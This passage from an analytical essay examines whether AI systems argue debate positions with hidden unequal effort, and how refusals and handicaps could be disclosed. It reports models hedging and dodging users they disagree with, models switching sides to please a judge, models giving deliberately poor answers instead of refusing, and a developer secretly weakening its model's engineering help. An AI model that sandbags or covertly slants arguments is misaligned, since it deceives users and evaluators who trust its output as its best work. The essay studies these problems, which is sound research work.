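Two models then debated each question, with three turns each of about 200 words. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with instructions to be analytical and objective. Carro and colleagues scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

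p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. They treated each model as two players, one arguing for its beliefs and the other against them. All four models earned higher ratings when they argued for their beliefs.

Carro and colleagues show the size of these gaps in charts rather than numbers, but describe them as uneven. When the debaters took turns, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost relatively little persuasiveness by arguing against their beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when arguing for its beliefs, but finished well behind overall because it did so much worse when arguing against them. Since o3 was the strongest debater of the four and Gemini one of the two weakest, debating skill seems a poor guide to how evenly a model argues.

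The difficulty of defending the rejected positions could explain this result even if the models did not hold back. On some questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than she has or whether a judge should take a bribe, almost anyone would struggle to defend one of the answers. The models favour honesty in such cases, and a debater who argues for the bribe will probably lose however hard it tries. Having every model argue both positions makes the contest fair between models, but it does not separate the effect of a model's belief from the merits of the position, because each model always favours the same position on a given question.

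The judge's leanings add to the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the same position in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. It seems likely that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs, since developers train all these models to be honest and law-abiding. If so, the favoured positions would win even with equal effort on both sides.

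The ratings of argument quality also fit this explanation. Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, one for the debater's belief and one against, without revealing which was which. GPT-5-chat more often chose the argument against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debaters also attacked their opponents slightly more when they argued against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues compare this with human liars, who work harder and tell longer, more elaborate stories, but doubt that the comparison holds for AI. The models may have tried at least as hard for the side they rejected, and lost because the judge disliked that side. GPT-5-chat may have had biases of its own, so the ratings don't prove this either.

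A cleaner test would take questions on which two models disagree and have both models argue the same position before the same judge. If the model that believed the position won more often, the merits of the position could not explain the difference. Until someone runs that test, the experiment shows only that favoured positions win more often, not that models handicap the others.

In the same experiments, when the debaters took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second, an imbalance unrelated to belief. In all but one pairing of models, the effect was far larger than chance would explain. The second debater can answer everything the first has said in that round, and nobody answers its final turn. A system that argued equally hard for both sides could still tilt a debate by always letting the same side speak last.

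A debate could also tilt if a model chooses its side to please the judge. Before the debates in which the models took turns, Carro and colleagues let one model choose its side after reading a description of a judge likely to reject its belief, such as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their belief and chose the side the judge would like, but they rarely did so when given no description.

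A system that writes both sides of a debate doesn't have to choose one, but it might put more effort into the side its user seems to prefer. The experiment didn't test this. If it happens, different users would get debates biased in different directions, and a developer who averaged the results across users might find no bias.

### Two stances on feminism

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 UK adults whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some participants then recorded their own views as a control group, while the others had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o, averaging about ten minutes. The model had no assigned stance for one group, supported the view that feminism had not gone far enough for another, and supported the view that feminism had gone too far for a third. The researchers told the model to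 maintain its stance "if tenable" but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

| | No assigned stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, compared with the control group | −0.37 | −0.96 | +0.38 |
| Conversations in which the model introduced new evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Conversations in which it addressed the user's reasons | 74.4% | 84.8% | 51.8% |

The model moved people towards whichever stance it held, but further towards "not far enough". With the "too far" stance, it hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 56–66% in the other two groups, and changed the subject to avoid a point in 55%, compared with 21–27%. With the "not far enough" stance, it tended to combine praise for the user's insight, new evidence and a fresh framing of the user's point. With the "too far" stance, it largely dropped that combination and tended to pair evidence with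 leading questions instead.

The largest difference appeared when the user disagreed with the model. A model arguing that feminism had not gone far enough addressed the reasons of 82.7% of these users. A model arguing that feminism had gone too far addressed the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 91.7% of those who agreed. In a debate this would be a serious failing, because an advocate who answers only its supporters doesn't show the judge how its position stands up to objections.

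Participants rated the conversations as about equally persuasive in all three groups, which is the "poker face" of the title. They found the "too far" conversations less pleasant and further from their own beliefs than conversations with no assigned stance. Each participant heard only one stance, so nobody could compare a confident case with an evasive one, as a debate judge can. The ratings still suggest that listeners may not notice when an advocate backs away from arguing if it stays friendly.

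Frantzi and colleagues theorise that the "too far" stance conflicted with a leaning GPT-4o acquired in training. The group with no assigned stance offers some support, because the model moved those people towards "not far enough" without being instructed to. But the study did not test this hypothesis against the alternatives. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that coherent and widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer. The words "if tenable" also allowed the model to soften a position that was hard to defend, so some of the hedging may have been the result of following the prompt.

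The difference in persuasion depends partly on the comparison group. Compared with the group with no assigned stance, the "not far enough" group ended 0.59 points further towards its model's stance, and the "too far" group ended 0.75 points further towards its model's stance. By that measure, assigning the less favoured stance changed opinion at least as much as assigning the other. The uneven result against the control group may come mainly from the direction that an ordinary conversation with GPT-4o took. That direction could reflect bias in the model or facts that people learned or remembered while talking.

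The evasions are therefore better evidence of a handicap than the opinion shifts. To test whether the model was handicapped, researchers could ask it for its strongest case that feminism has gone too far. If it then gave more evidence and answered critics of that view, the earlier conversations fell short of its best, but if it still hedged and changed the subject, it may not have been able to do better.

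The measurements also have limits. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified the 452 conversations and agreed with a human coder about 92% of the time on a test set of only 19 conversations. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Some developers' own even-handedness scores suggest that newer models may argue more evenly.

Some handicaps are closer to being intentional. Researchers found in 2025 that some models give deliberately poor answers instead of refusing, a practice that Anthropic's constitution for its models forbids. A developer can also decide to weaken a model's answers without telling users, though the clearest example involved help with engineering, not a debate.

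### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also published a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For most restricted subjects, users could see when a safeguard took effect. If a request about cybersecurity or biology set off a filter, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that its early data showed no such switch in more than 95% of sessions.

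Anthropic treated the development of frontier language models differently. According to the extract in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, this covered work such as building the systems that train new models or designing the chips that run them. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and the user would not see that anything had changed.

thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before the model processed it. It could apply steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. Or it could use fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

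Anthropic's reasons, given in the same document, were that recent models could speed up their own development and that its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to build competing models. It said that enforcing this rule through the model would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

An engineer who read Anthropic's disclosure therefore knew that Fable 5 sometimes gave worse help than it could, but she could not find out whether it had done so for her. Few users would have known about the policy at all, since the passage disclosing it was, as Fortune (2026) put it, buried in a 319-page document.

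Researchers, developers and policy experts began objecting within hours of the release, Fortune reported. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, said Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the model would secretly make itself less intelligent so that the average engineer wouldn't notice, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*.

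Some of this anger was about the restriction itself, and Brown's complaint would apply equally to a visible one. Other critics distinguished between a disclosed gap and a hidden handicap. Interconnects found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and called the hidden limit the damaging part.

Researchers also objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations and work on advanced models, WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

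Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to program a promising new training method, and the hidden limit makes the code slightly worse. The method performs badly in her tests, so she wrongly concludes that it doesn't work and abandons it. She makes this mistake because she assumes the model was doing its best, just as the panel did with the case against assisted dying.

Journalists disagreed about what the limit did. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said Fable 5 quietly passed requests to a lesser model, although Anthropic had written that it would not switch models for these requests.

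### The security argument for silence

Anthropic backed down within 48 hours, telling WIRED that it would make the limit visible and that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) quotes this statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, along with a longer one explaining why Anthropic had kept the limit hidden. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false alarms.

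The argument for giving no notice is roughly that someone who sees one knows the filter caught the request, and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. To prevent this, the filter must also catch the rewordings, which requires a wider filter that catches more innocent requests. Without a notice, the person gets no hint about where the boundary lies, so a narrower filter may be enough.

This advantage is real but smaller than it looks. Engineers who are caught by a hidden limit by mistake don't know it and can't complain, so outsiders have little way to check a claim of very few false alarms. Each mistake also does more harm. Suppose a visible filter wrongly catches 100 engineers and a hidden one only ten. The 100 engineers know they have a weaker model and can look for help elsewhere, while the ten may build on bad work for months. The secrecy was also incomplete. A determined competitor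 could read the system card and compare Fable 5's answers with another model's, so the people most likely to be fooled were those with no reason to check.

After the reversal, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, and developers who reached the model through their own software would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic recorded the change in a revised system card. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

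Anthropic acknowledged that the visible version might flag requests that broke no rule, and said it was adjusting its filters to reduce such errors, according to Exame's *Anthropic volta atrás em medida que impedia construção de IAs avançadas* (2026). It is unclear how many more false alarms the change caused.

Users can at least complain about false alarms they can see. They soon posted examples from the cybersecurity and biology filters online. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It still blocked work such as virology and toxicology. The complaints may not have caused the change, but users of a hidden filter would have had no examples to post.

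In late November, Anthropic still had to deny that it trained Claude to sabotage users' work (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*). It said that it had removed the hidden safeguards in June, and it blamed some recent reports on an overcautious model. That may well be true, but a user who gets a disappointing answer can't easily tell caution from sabotage, and now knows that Anthropic once chose to weaken answers in secret.

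### From engineering help to moral argument

The episode shows that a leading developer could weaken its model's answers on a chosen subject and was willing to do so without telling the people affected. Altering prompts or steering a model's internal activity could presumably weaken an argument as well as code. But Anthropic aimed this limit at engineering requests, and the episode is not evidence that it or any other developer has secretly weakened the case for a moral position. The 0.03% figure also doesn't indicate how often debates are lopsided.

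Engineers were also unusually well placed to object. They could run the code, time it and compare it with another model's, and they had the expertise and public standing to make Anthropic respond in two days. The panel can't test an argument against assisted dying in the same way. If a developer weakened that argument without disclosing it, opponents of assisted dying would have the most reason to complain, but they might never see the debate.

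The security argument is also weaker for most moral questions. Good advice on training a frontier model gives a competitor a capability that Anthropic wanted to withhold, whereas a good argument against assisted dying only helps the panel understand its decision better. Anthropic's reasoning applies better when an argument could itself be dangerous, such as a case for terrorist violence that a recruiter might use. A developer might fear that the recruiter would learn from an open refusal how to reword his request.

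Even there, a hidden handicap is likely to mislead the wrong people. The recruiter already knows the arguments for his cause, so he will probably notice that the system's version is weak and try again or write his own. A student who asks for both sides to understand why people join such movements is less likely to notice. She may conclude that the movements' arguments are too weak to persuade anyone, and be unprepared for a recruiter who argues well.

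## Disclosing refusals and labelling the positions a system will not argue

If the system had told that student it would not argue the movement's case in full, she would have known to look elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules that call for this kind of disclosure, and the US government has written a looser one for the models it buys. None of these rules specifies what a notice to a judge should contain. Lawyers have more experience with this problem, because they sometimes decline to argue a side that a court needs to hear.

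### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave. When Claude helps with all or part of a task, Anthropic wants it either to do its best or to make clear where it is falling short. If Claude declines, it should act as a "transparent conscientious objector", refusing openly rather than pretending to comply and deliberately doing the task badly.

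Under this rule, Claude could have given the panel two full cases, declined to write "The case against", or written the four bullet points and said that it was holding back. It could not have presented those bullet points as its best work. Anthropic lets Claude keep its reasons to itself, although elsewhere in the document Anthropic objects to a model that waters down a task without telling the user why. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses and keep the reasons private, but Claude should by default still be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can go elsewhere.

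The rule against sandbagging doesn't cover a leaning that Claude picked up in training and hasn't noticed. It also applies only to Claude, not to Anthropic, which secretly limited Claude Fable 5 until users objected.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI asked its assistant to say explicitly when it cannot fulfil an instruction, and then to follow the rest. It listed selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as examples of steering. It also barred the assistant from quietly applying instructions that would mislead the user. Even open refusals can steer users, because a system that declined to argue one party's side in debate after debate would shape what its users heard, even if it never misled them about any single debate.

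OpenAI added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promised never to use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. Otherwise, objectivity is a default that users and outside developers can override only with an explicit instruction, which OpenAI requires so that the change stays visible.

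If a campaign group built a debating app on OpenAI's model and told it to favour assisted dying, the panel would not see the instruction. The Model Spec's rule against misleading users should prevent this hidden steering. But OpenAI encourages but does not require outside developers to follow its transparency principles, so the panel would depend on the model to resist the instruction. The rule isn't evidence that OpenAI's models comply, because the company calls the Model Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do.

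### What the US government asks of the models it buys

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. Agencies may buy only models developed to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

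Under this exception, openness can substitute for neutrality. A developer that made its model favour assisted dying could still sell it to an agency if users could easily find out about the bias. A deliberate hidden handicap would break the rule, but a disclosed gap probably would not. The word "intentionally" excludes accidental handicaps from the rule.

The order doesn't define "readily accessible". Trump directed that vendors be allowed to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor could give all of these to a purchasing officer, and the civil servant who later reads the debate might never learn that they exist. The order also has a political aim. Its only example of an ideological dogma is "DEI", or diversity, equity and inclusion. A vendor anxious to keep a contract might, in the name of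 neutrality, handicap arguments that officials dislike.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) dropped that example when it restated the principle in its guidance to agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, user guides, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies may also ask which types of output the vendor's filters restrict and request the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. These last two items would be the most useful to someone checking a debate. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

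Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, adopted a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause no longer bans embedded partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They have seven days to tell the government about a change that materially increases bias. Without the ban, vendors have less reason to make an ideological judgment accessible to users.

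The Pentagon kept the original principles. In its memo of 20 October 2026, it calls compliance mandatory and supplies contract language that its departments can adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output may break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Both agencies have concentrated on what the vendor owes the government. A person reading a debate can complain about a handicap only after noticing it.

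### What lawyers do when they will not argue

In *Anders v. California* (1967), a court-appointed lawyer studied his client's conviction for possessing marijuana and concluded that an appeal had no merit. He said so in a letter to the appeal court and filed no brief. The court refused to appoint another lawyer, so Anders argued the appeal himself and lost.

The Supreme Court held that the letter was not enough. A lawyer who finds an appeal wholly frivolous may ask to withdraw, but must file a brief pointing to anything in the record that might arguably support the appeal. The client receives a copy and can add his own points. The court then examines the case itself, and if it finds an arguable point, it must provide a lawyer to argue the appeal.

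Even with these protections, a court may examine an appeal less closely once the defendant's own lawyer has called it hopeless. California later adopted a procedure in which the lawyer summarises the case and offers no opinion on whether the appeal is frivolous. The Supreme Court approved it by five votes to four in *Smith v. Robbins* (2000).

The Justice Department normally defends federal statutes in court. If it decides not to defend one because it considers the statute unconstitutional, 28 U.S.C. 530D requires the Attorney General to report the decision and the reasons for it to Congress within 30 days, and early enough for either house to join the case. The Attorney General may leave out classified or privileged details, but must note each omission and the reason for it.

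This procedure mattered in *United States v. Windsor* (2013). Edith Windsor's wife died in 2009. The Defense of Marriage Act barred the federal government from recognising their marriage, so Windsor had to pay $363,053 in estate tax that a man's widow would not have owed. She sued for a refund. In February 2011, while the case was pending, Attorney General Eric Holder told Congress that he and President Obama considered the relevant part of the Act unconstitutional and that the Justice Department would stop defending it. A legal group from the House of Representatives defended it instead.

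The Supreme Court struck down that part of the Act by five votes to four. By then the government agreed with Windsor but still refused to pay her. The majority thought it could properly decide the case anyway, partly because the House group had argued the other side so vigorously. In *Johnson*, by contrast, the landlord had secretly arranged both sides. Holder also said openly that his reason was a judgment on the merits, and the position he abandoned still had a capable advocate.

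The House had an advocate because Congress could afford lawyers and knew in time that it needed them. Even so, the House nearly lost him. It had hired Paul Clement, whose law firm withdrew from the case amid criticism, and he resigned from the firm to continue. A citizens' panel with an afternoon to decide could easily fail to find an advocate.

### A label for the panel's debate

These practices suggest that a notice should name the position and state whether the system refused to argue it or argued it with limits. It should give the reasons and, if some are confidential, state that. It should also point to someone else who argues the position, early enough for the judge to hear them.

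Suppose the panel had used an AI service run by a hospital group, which had told the system never to criticise doctors or hospitals. The label might read:

> The case presented here against changing the law is incomplete. The hospital group that runs this service does not let its AI system criticise doctors or hospitals on any subject. The system therefore left out evidence that doctors sometimes misapply the safeguards, and the arguments that depend on it. The rule did not restrict the case for changing the law, and it is not a judgement about which side is right. Disability-rights groups that oppose the change make the full case, and the panel's organisers can invite one to speak before the vote.

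The hospital group may have been thinking only of lawsuits when it wrote its rule. The rule is worded neutrally, but it hurts one side far more than the other, and the group has an interest in how people see its doctors. A panel member who reads the label can take this into account.

She also learns from the sample label what to look for. It doesn't show her where to settle between the worked example's 25% and 43%, but she can ask the organisers for evidence on safeguards and read it. A vaguer notice, such as "this case may be incomplete", would leave her to guess.

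Naming the missing argument will sometimes be dangerous. If a system declines to write a recruiter's best case for terrorist violence, the label shouldn't summarise that case. The developer can still use the label to tell the student that the case is incomplete for safety reasons and that it has withheld the details, much as the Attorney General must do with classified material. The student could then go to historians of such movements, who explain their appeal without trying to recruit anyone.

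If weak reasons make people overlook better ones, as Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman thought, labelling a very weak case as limited may help the panel less than plainly refusing to argue it. The system might then do better to leave the second heading empty and name someone willing to argue that side. Researchers could easily compare the two approaches.

The organisers could also get the missing case from another company's model, which would be quicker than finding a speaker. They would have to check that the second model argued about as well as the first. Otherwise they would replace a disclosed gap with a mismatch that the panel might not notice.

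### One notice or a public list

A developer could label each affected debate, or publish a standing list of the positions its system refuses or limits. Section 530D uses both approaches. The Attorney General must report refusals to defend a statute in a particular case, as well as any general policy of not enforcing a statute on the ground that it is unconstitutional.

A list of the positions a system refuses to argue helps outsiders see patterns that the judges of a single debate could not. If a system refuses to argue 40 positions, and 35 of them are held mostly by one political party, a journalist with the list can ask the developer to explain the imbalance. A list also makes it harder to invent a convenient reason for a refusal. If the hospital group claims that its system never criticises doctors, anyone can ask for a debate on another medical subject and see whether the rule applies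 there too.

But few judges would read a list. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers on the websites of 90 software companies opened the licence agreement. A panel's organisers might be more diligent, but the judges would probably learn about a gap only from a notice beside the debate.

No list of the positions a system will not argue could be complete, because a system may argue for assisted dying in general but refuse when a user describes a particular patient. Whether it refuses may also depend on how a question is worded. The judge of a debate needs a notice more than the list, because a notice can report what happened in that debate. The list is mainly for people who hold developers to account, but each notice could link to the relevant entry so that judges can check it too.

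Publishing a list carries some risk of helping people evade safeguards, but that risk is easy to overstate for moral positions. A recruiter could find out that a system won't advocate terrorist violence by asking it once, so he would learn almost nothing new from the list. The exact wording that triggers a filter is more sensitive, and the list doesn't need to include it.

### Refusals that read as verdicts

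A judge may take a refusal to mean that the position is indefensible, and an unexplained refusal practically invites her to. In the worked example, a judge who learned that the system would not argue position B, for reasons unrelated to its merits, stayed at 50%. Suppose instead that she gets no reason. She guesses that systems refuse to argue 10% of the positions that are better supported and 30% of those that are not. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in B falls to

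0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

She ends exactly where the deceived judge ended after a weak case. If the refusal had nothing to do with merit, her entire 25-point fall is a mistake, compared with about 18 points of the deceived judge's. A bare refusal can therefore distort a judge's view more than a hidden handicap does. But a judge who sees a refusal at least knows that nobody has argued B, and can look for someone who will.

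This counts against Anthropic's decision to let Claude withhold its reasons for refusing. Sometimes the reason has to stay private, but it would often be enough to name a general category, such as a legal restriction, a safety rule, a business's choice or the developer's own view of the merits. The judge in the example would have no reason to lower her estimate to 25% if she knew that the refusal was due to a hospital's fear of lawsuits.

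She has to take the stated reason on trust, though, and a developer that dislikes a position has an incentive to give a more neutral one. If the developer does refuse on the merits, it should say so, as Holder did. For example, a system might decline to write the case for torturing animals for amusement because its developer considers the position indefensible. Readers can then treat the refusal as a company's opinion and decide how much weight to give it. They may reasonably give it more weight on cruelty to animals than on assisted dying.

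### Disclosure that makes advice worse

Experiments on conflicts of interest raise a more troubling possibility. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in jars they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined each jar more closely gave them a suggestion. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more if the estimator was accurate, while others earned more if the estimator guessed high. The researchers told some estimators about this conflict of interest but not others.

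| Adviser's interest | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Wanted a high guess, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| Wanted a high guess, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosure did make the estimators more sceptical. When the conflict was public, the advisers' suggestions rose by about $4, while the estimates rose by little more than $1. But this scepticism did not offset the added exaggeration, and the estimators earned less than they did without disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned their listeners, and also exaggerated to counteract the discount they expected.

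The same effect could undo the benefit of labelling a debate. In the worked example, the hidden handicap removed half of the strong cases for B and moved the judge an average of 12.5 points. Suppose that, once a label is in place, the developer stops worrying about the problem and the handicap grows until it removes three-quarters of them. A judge who ignored the label would then move 18.75 points. The label helps only if it leads her to undo more than a third of that shift, because

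(18.75 − 12.5) / 18.75 = 1/3.

Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found a similar pattern with house prices. *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither that harm nor any benefit in a different advice game. Deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure, and advisers did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing.

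Who makes the disclosure also matters. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted an adviser less after hearing about a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private. Panel members may worry little about offending a machine, but it would still be prudent for the organisers to present the label rather than the system.

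These experiments studied human advisers with money at stake, and the results may not apply to AI systems. A warning need not give a model the sense of permission it can give a person, but the model might still produce a less thorough case if its instructions say the case will be labelled. Researchers could test this by asking a model for the same limited case twice, mentioning the label in only one request, and having supporters of the position compare the results.

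Developers may also respond to disclosure more constructively than the advisers in the coin experiment, who could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they expected to have to disclose it. A developer or a hospital group likewise chooses most of its restrictions. If it had to print the ban on criticising doctors beside every affected debate, it might drop the ban to avoid embarrassment.

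### Boilerplate and unknown handicaps

A company might put a notice on every debate to avoid missing a handicapped one, but the notice does little good unless it appears only on the handicapped debates. Suppose one debate in ten has the handicap from the worked example, and all ten carry the words "one side may be incomplete". A judge who takes this to mean a one-in-ten chance of a handicap and reads a weak case for B should put B at 28%. She would put B at 25% with no warning, and at 43% if she knew the debate was handicapped.

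Disclosure requires the company to know which debate is affected. It knows about restrictions it wrote, such as the ban on criticising doctors, but may not know about a leaning that came from training. Such a leaning is one possible explanation for GPT-4o's evasions on feminism. Asking the model whether it did its best wouldn't reliably help, because a model that can't detect its own leaning could answer yes without lying.

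Labels may even make these unknown handicaps more misleading. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false news headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. Without labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When the researchers labelled some of the false headlines as false, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines left unlabelled. People apparently took a missing label as a sign that someone had checked the headline and found nothing wrong.

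A panel used to seeing honest labels could make the same mistake about a debate without one. The developer could explain that a label covers only the restrictions it knows about. But that caveat applies to every debate, so it would have to appear on all of them, and readers would soon learn to skip it.

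## Auditing a debate for unequal effort

A developer can label only the handicaps it knows about, so someone has to look for the others. The usual method is *paired prompts*, in which a tester makes the same request for two opposing positions and compares the answers. This finds a good deal of unequal treatment, but when one answer is weaker, the comparison can't show whether the system put in less effort or the position had less to support it.

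### How paired prompts work

Anthropic released an open version of the test in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. One pair consists of a request about Democratic healthcare policy and another about Republican healthcare policy. Some requests are for a persuasive essay, others for a review of the evidence or a funny story.

The model answers each request separately. Another AI model, the grader, then compares the two answers on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The second is whether the answers acknowledge the other side, such as in a sentence beginning "however", and the third is whether the model refuses a request.

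The second measure can make a biased model look open-minded. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model that put caveats in every case against assisted dying and in no case for it would score 50%, higher than either. Only the even-handedness rating could expose this pattern.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading, and Anthropic checked it against other models. Claude agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 about even-handedness on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The AI graders were consistent, but they could share the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never engaged with the request. A grader that makes this mistake would also miss many hidden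 handicaps.

Some evidence suggests that the test reacts to a known slant. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers written from openly progressive or conservative viewpoints. The original model scored 82.0% for even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs, and the copies scored 49.8%. Copies trained on answers labelled with their slant scored 64.8% when asked for unbiased answers. The researchers warn that their grader may have favoured the style of the training answers, because a model from the same family wrote them. That would have raised the copies' scores, so it can't explain the fall.

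### Newer scores and subtler slants

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and UC Berkeley ran Anthropic's pairs on newer models in May 2026. The table compares the scores they reported in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) with Anthropic's own.

| Developer | Anthropic's test, November 2025 | Phan and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
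| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4, 96% | Grok 4.3, 53% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 95% | Claude Opus 4.7, 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 89% | GPT-5.5, 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4, 66% | – |
| DeepSeek | – | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 82% |

The two teams used different graders and settings, so the columns don't show how much any developer's models changed. Grok's fall from 96% to 53% may be partly due to these differences.

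Phan and colleagues think that a model can score well on this test and still slant its answers. They asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity and got ten numbered objections to the religion and its institutions. When they asked it to criticise Islam, they got a refusal to make a blanket attack, followed by a shorter list that mostly blamed governments, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations.

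They catalogue 38 techniques of this kind in seven categories: selecting information, framing it, choosing words, assigning blame, citing sources, deflecting arguments and demanding more proof from one side. One technique is burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, and another is calling a question "complex" only when the conclusion is unwelcome. The panel's bullet point, "some people worry about pressure on disabled patients, though safeguards may address this", contains at least two techniques. It doesn't say who is worried, and it undercuts the worry with "though" before developing it. Either choice would be defensible alone, so a reader would have to check whether the case for assisted dying received the same treatment.

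To measure this, Phan and colleagues took 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and asked models in several wordings why each was good, bad, right or wrong. One grader compared the rhetoric of the two answers, and another rated helpfulness, or how directly each answer did what the user asked. GPT-5.5, which scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs, scored 38.0% here for consistent rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 39.3% and 64.3%. The rhetoric score averages three-point ratings, so 38.0% doesn't mean 62% of the pairs were slanted.

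The wording of the request also affected helpfulness. Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% when the request began "Argue that", the form closest to a debate, and 38.9% when it began "Tell me how". A panel might therefore get a better case by asking the system to argue than by asking it to explain.

Some of the measured inconsistency may be justified. The pairs include atheism and evangelicalism, as well as the commentators Hasan Piker and Nick Fuentes. Nobody has shown that the members of each pair are equally good, so an honest answer might praise one more than the other.

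### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues also tried to correct the problem. They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half asked how good or bad some political position, policy or figure was, and the training rewarded direct answers and penalised refusals and heavy hedging. The other half simply asked about a topic. For each of these, the researchers had another model write one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant, and a grader placed Qwen's answer between them. The reward was

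reward = balance × helpfulness,

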